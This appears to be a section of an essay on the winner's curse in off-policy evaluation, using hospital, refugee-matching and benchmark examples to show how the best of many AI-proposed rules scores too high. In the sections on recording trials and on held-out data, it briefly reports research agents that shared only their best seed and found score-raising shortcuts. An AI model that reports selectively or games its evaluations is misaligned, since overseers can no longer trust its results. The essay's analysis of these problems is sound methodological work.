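Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients, each randomly given one of 16 combinations of drug and dose. Half of them recovered. A proposed rule specifies one combination for each patient. About one patient in 16 received the combination the rule specifies, so the hospital can score the rule on about 625 patients. Their recovery rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 625), or 2 percentage points.

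Now suppose an AI system submits 10,000 rules, none better than current practice. If their errors are independent, the expected-maximum formula used earlier for backtests implies that the best rule will score about 3.86 standard errors too high. That rule will appear to raise the recovery rate from 50% to 57.7%, and a significance test on it alone would give a p-value of about 0.0001. Generating and scoring 10,000 proposals would cost about $180 at the price of Gençay's cheaper searches.

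The errors would not be independent. Two rules that agree on 90% of patients share about 90% of the patients used to score them, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.9. If every pair of rules has the same correlation, the expected gain of the best rule shrinks as follows.

| Correlation between errors | Apparent gain of the best worthless rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5 points |
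| 0.9 | 2.4 points |
| 0.99 | 0.8 points |

These figures are averages, and all the rules can still benefit from the same luck. At 0.9, the best rule would still appear more than 5 points better in about 9% of such searches. Near-copies also reduce the best rule's apparent advantage less than one might expect if they fall into many distinct groups. If the 10,000 rules were equivalent to only 100 independent ones, the best would still appear 5 points better.

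Some proposals may have real merit. Suppose the rules' true effects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, and their errors are independent. On average, the best-scoring rule will then show a gain of 8.6 points, of which 1.7 are real. The hospital would have good reason to consider that rule, but should expect far less than 8.6 points from it.

### Evidence from logged decisions

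Researchers have found the same problem in logged data without referring to finance, and they usually call it the "winner's curse" or "optimizer's curse". In *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, Saito and Nomura (2024) simulated a search much like the hospital's. A program tried 1,000 settings for a decision rule and scored each on 1,000 logged decisions, using a method that is unbiased for any single rule.

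In one case, the search greatly improved the logged score but left true performance unchanged. In another, the existing rule was already very good, and the search replaced it with a significantly worse one that had a substantially higher logged score. An optimizer that learned from earlier scores reached higher logged scores than random search, but its true results were no better and sometimes worse.

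Many organisations train a model to predict how each person would have done under each action, then add up the predictions for the proposed rule, instead of reweighting their records as in the hospital example. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found that 53 of 55 recent papers in *Management Science* estimated improvements this way. They built a simulation of refugee resettlement in which no way of assigning refugees to cities could beat random assignment. The prediction method still reported an employment gain of around 60%. Published estimates of the benefit of real refugee matching range from 22% to 75%.

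Researchers who develop refugee matching responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). They reanalyzed the original US data, in which 33.7% of refugees found work, using the observed outcomes of people whom the agency had happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them. The predictive model had implied a gain of 13.2 percentage points. Reweighting the observed outcomes gave 14.2 points, and combining reweighting with the model gave 9.6. These estimates are weak evidence against a large exaggeration in the original figure, because their 95% intervals ran from about zero to 29 points and from −4 to 24, respectively. Some variants had narrower intervals that excluded zero.

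A randomized trial in Switzerland provides better evidence. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,000 refugee cases that the Swiss migration authority placed between 2020 and 2023. An algorithm recommended a canton for half of the cases, and the rest received a recommendation that imitated existing practice. Neither the refugees nor the placement officers knew which kind of recommendation a case had received. Over three years, the algorithm raised the share of months in work by 2.2 percentage points from a base of 22.3%, a gain of about 10%.

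The algorithm worked, but its gain was less than half the lowest gain in the published backtests. Selection is one possible reason. Others are that the Swiss version had no data on education or language skills, that quotas limited its choices, and that the pandemic changed the labor market just after the trial began. For refugees placed in 2022 and 2023, the gain was about 17%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 30%, which overlaps the lower backtests, but this comparison was not planned in advance.

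### How other fields differ from finance

The entries below are rough judgments, and individual cases vary a lot.

| Field | Noise compared with likely gains | Size of the log | Outcomes of untaken actions | Do others adapt? | Live trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading | Very high | Decades of prices, but only one history | Visible for small trades | Yes, often quickly | Easy to start, slow to give an answer |
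| Hospital treatment | High | Thousands to millions of patients | Hidden | Rarely | Slow, and can harm patients |
| Online recommendations | Moderate | Often millions of choices | Hidden | Somewhat | Cheap and fast |
| Retail pricing | Moderate | Thousands to millions of sales | Hidden | Yes, customers and rivals | Fairly cheap, usually reversible |
| National policy | High | Few countries and years | Hidden | Yes | Slow, sometimes irreversible |

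In one respect, finance is the easiest field in the table. Small trades barely move prices, so a backtest can use every day in the record, whereas the hospital had to discard the records of 94% of its patients.

The problem is worse for proposals that differ from past practice. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested methods for evaluating rules that decide who receives a limited treatment. Reweighting was off by more than 10% in 8% of cases when the logged decisions came from a rule similar to the proposed one, and in 32% of cases when they came from an unrelated rule. In these tests, the analyst knew how likely the old rule was to take each action. When the analyst had to estimate those probabilities, as is common with hospital records, between 37% and 63% of the results were off by more than 10%.

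An AI system is most valuable when it proposes something people would not have tried, but past records are least informative about such proposals. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) suggests keeping a new rule close to the one that collected the data. That makes the score more reliable but rules out many of the most original ideas.

Finance is also harder because a profitable trade often stops working once others copy it. A better way to choose heart drugs doesn't stop working because other hospitals adopt it, although antibiotics are an exception because bacteria adapt. Researchers also can't collect another century of stock market history the way a hospital network can collect another 100,000 patient records. I therefore expect a well-tested treatment rule to keep more of its measured benefit than a trading strategy, provided the hospital had enough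 relevant records. Pricing is closer to finance because rivals can respond.

### Why reusing benchmarks did little harm

The best counter-evidence comes from machine learning. Researchers have tuned image-recognition models against the same public test sets for years, which should have produced severe overfitting. To check whether it had, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two of the most popular benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

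Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet test and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If later models had mainly learned the quirks of the old test, their advantage should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images. When they kept only the easiest new ImageNet images, the models almost regained their original accuracy.

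*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) looked at more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants could check their scores repeatedly on one set of held-back data, while a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The paper found "little evidence of substantial overfitting".

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tested this forbidden practice by training 36,000 models and choosing their settings either on separate validation data or on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, but by 1.3 to 2.8 points on a language task with 2,767 examples in total. The best model stayed in first place on all five benchmarks when every model was tuned on the test set.

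The expected-maximum formula helps explain why the harm was so small. ImageNet's test has 50,000 images, so the measured accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 0.18 percentage points. The best of 10,000 equally good models with independent errors would gain only 0.7 points by luck, compared with 7.7 in the hospital example. Real differences between models were also large, with the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested ranging from 21% to 83% accuracy. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* argues that similar models leave less room for one of them to win by luck. Every image also has a known correct label, so any model can be scored on all of them.

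Few of these conditions hold for a hospital with 625 usable patients and proposals that differ by a point or two. A company with millions of randomized recommendations is closer to the ImageNet case and can probably trust a large logged gain. Even then, the benchmark studies mainly support using scores to rank candidates, because accuracy fell by more than 10 points after a careful attempt to reproduce the test. A hospital also needs to know the size of a gain to decide whether it outweighs a new rule's costs and side effects.

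Overfitting also depends on the search method. Fregonara and colleagues tried only 30 random settings per run and note that methods that learn from earlier scores could overfit more. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) had AI models repeatedly improve the software around other AI agents. In 115 of 162 runs (71%), the final version scored lower on the test than the best validation score seen during the search. Without any bias, that should happen in about half of the runs. Harder test tasks may explain some of the difference.

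### A Sharpe ratio for shortlists

The clearest case of a finance measure entering off-policy evaluation is SharpeRatio@k, the measure that Kiyohara and colleagues use to judge shortlists for live trials. For the *k* rules that a scoring method ranks highest,

SharpeRatio@k is the difference between the true value of the best rule on the shortlist and the value of the current rule, divided by the standard deviation of the true values on the shortlist.

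The current rule takes the place of the risk-free investment. Suppose its value is 10, and one scoring method produces a shortlist with true values of 14, 13 and 12, while another produces 14, 9 and 4. Testing either shortlist would find the same best rule, but testing the second would also expose users to two rules worse than the current one. The first shortlist has a ratio of 4.9 and the second 1.0.

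Kiyohara and colleagues compared scoring methods on seven simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole, with ten runs of each. The best method under the new measure differed from the best under rank correlation in 36 of the 70 runs, from the best under mean squared error in 42, and from the best under regret, which measures only how good the top choice is, in 59. An accurate scoring method is therefore not always the safest one for choosing live trials.

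Like the original Sharpe ratio, SharpeRatio@k penalizes good surprises. A shortlist with values of 20, 14 and 14 is better in every position than one with 14, 13 and 12, but its ratio is lower, at 3.5. SharpeRatio@k also requires the true value of each rule, which researchers know in a simulation but a hospital doesn't. It helps researchers choose a scoring method, but it doesn't correct a score for the number of proposals tried.

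### Recording trials and discounting scores

First, the evaluation program should record every proposal that anyone scores on the log, because the proposer may not report everything. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes research agents that ran a method with many random seeds and shared only the best result.

The discount for luck can be fairly accurate when there is a record of how many candidates were tried. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) examined programs that use a language model to rewrite another model's instructions. In one run, the program scored nine versions on the same 100 questions. The study's rough formula, based on √(2 ln *k*) for *k* versions, implied a gain of 3.8 points from luck alone, but a simulation with no real improvements gave a median gain of 2.6. Using the exact expected maximum of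 nine draws would have given 2.7. The rough formula therefore corrects too much for small searches.

The number of trials matters most when proposers have searched by different amounts. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated systems with identical true quality and reported each system's best score. That score was inflated by an average of 1.5 points for a system with three versions and 4.0 points for one with 50. When two such systems competed, the one that had tried more versions won 71% to 88% of the time. A hospital faces the same problem when it compares an AI system's best rule with a rule from its own doctors, and the problem is extreme if the doctors wrote only one rule.

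The discount should also depend on how many records support each proposal. Suppose true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point. An unusual rule shows a gain of 8 points with a standard error of 4, and a conventional one shows a gain of 3 points with a standard error of 1. Shrinking each estimate towards zero in proportion to its noise gives an expected gain of 0.5 points for the unusual rule and 1.5 for the conventional one, so the conventional rule now ranks higher. This result depends on the assumed spread of true effects, which may be wrong. If AI proposals vary more in quality than earlier human ones did, a hospital that estimates the spread from past experience will discount the best ones too heavily.

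As with backtests, near-copies make the trial count too high, and learning from earlier scores makes it too low.

### Data the proposer never saw

A fresh set of records removes selection bias if the hospital uses it only once. In the example, a worthless rule that appeared 7.7 points better would on average show no gain on new patients. But analysts often split the data without separating the records used to learn the rule from those used to score it. Li compared two common ways of splitting the data. Keeping the same rule and refitting only the model that predicts outcomes increased the overstatement by 16% to 36%. Learning the rule on one part and scoring it on another reduced the overstatement by 58% to 92%. These figures come from eight simulated settings, seven of which used the same set of people. In three real randomized trials, there was little overstatement to remove.

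Splitting the data doesn't help if the models trained on each half make the same errors. Suppose doctors rarely gave a drug to patients over 80. Both models may extrapolate from younger patients and predict a large benefit for older ones. An optimizer using the first model will then recommend the drug for patients over 80, and the second model will also predict that it helps them. Bastani and colleagues prove that such errors can be arbitrarily large even when the model is accurate on past data and the analyst has split the sample.

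Held-out records can also share a flaw with the rest of the log. If doctors gave a drug mainly to healthier patients, it will look effective in every part of the log. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* reports a similar failure, in which agents found shortcuts that raised their scores even on held-out data, though the higher scores did not reflect real quality. A language model may also have been trained on text about the held-out period, so records created after its training cutoff are preferable.

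### Starting small and limiting losses

A small live trial avoids many of these problems because it measures the new rule's effects directly. It can also quickly show that a proposal's score was far too high. If a hospital randomly assigns 1,200 patients to the new rule or to current practice, it has about an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 8 points. Confirming a gain of 2 points with the same reliability would take about 20,000 patients. As with the bank strategies, it is much easier to show that a proposal is worse than its score than to show that it is any good.

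Logged data and live tests work best together. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) notes that organisations may have many candidate rules but can test only a few because of cost and safety. In *Active Offline Policy Selection*, Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021) started with scores from logged data, then chose each live test based on earlier results and on how similar the rules were. This worked better than logged data or live tests alone on several benchmarks, including robotics tasks. Choosing the best of ten live tests reintroduces some selection bias, so the winner should get one more test before full adoption.

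Capping the possible loss makes it reasonable to try proposals that will probably fail. Suppose one pricing scheme in twenty works, a failed pilot costs a retailer $100,000, and a success earns $10 million. Trying all twenty would cost $1.9 million in failures and still be very profitable. So a company can distrust logged scores and still test many AI proposals. The crises described earlier happened when investors had no such cap and borrowed on the assumption that the historical estimate was right. But a cap doesn't improve a bad strategy, as Barton and colleagues found with their trading agents.

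### When a small trial misses the harm

A trial can miss rare harms. If a treatment rule kills one extra patient in 1,000, a pilot with 300 patients has a 74% chance of causing no extra deaths. A hospital could then extend the rule to 100,000 patients and cause about 100 extra deaths.

Delayed effects are even harder to detect. In the Swiss trial, the two groups had nearly the same employment rate throughout the first year. After three years, the share of cases with at least one adult in work was 5.2 percentage points higher in the algorithm's group. A one-year pilot would have missed this benefit, and also an equally large harm that took as long to appear. A longer pilot helps only if the organisation can wait for the results and doesn't expand the program in the meantime.

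Some effects appear only at scale. A price cut in ten shops may attract customers because rivals ignore it, but extending the cut to a thousand shops may start a price war. If a job program helps its participants get positions that others would have filled, a small trial will overstate its benefit to the country. Randomizing whole cities instead of individuals can reveal some of these effects, but it leaves far fewer independent units to compare.

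For irreversible actions, such as releasing a genetically modified insect or closing a country's last nuclear plants, stopping the trial may not undo the damage. An organisation can sometimes test a reversible version first, for example by releasing sterile insects, or study the likely mechanism of harm separately. If neither is possible, the highest score among thousands of AI proposals is very weak support for going ahead. The historical records probably miss slow harms just as the trial would, since a five-year log can't include a harm that takes ten years to appear.
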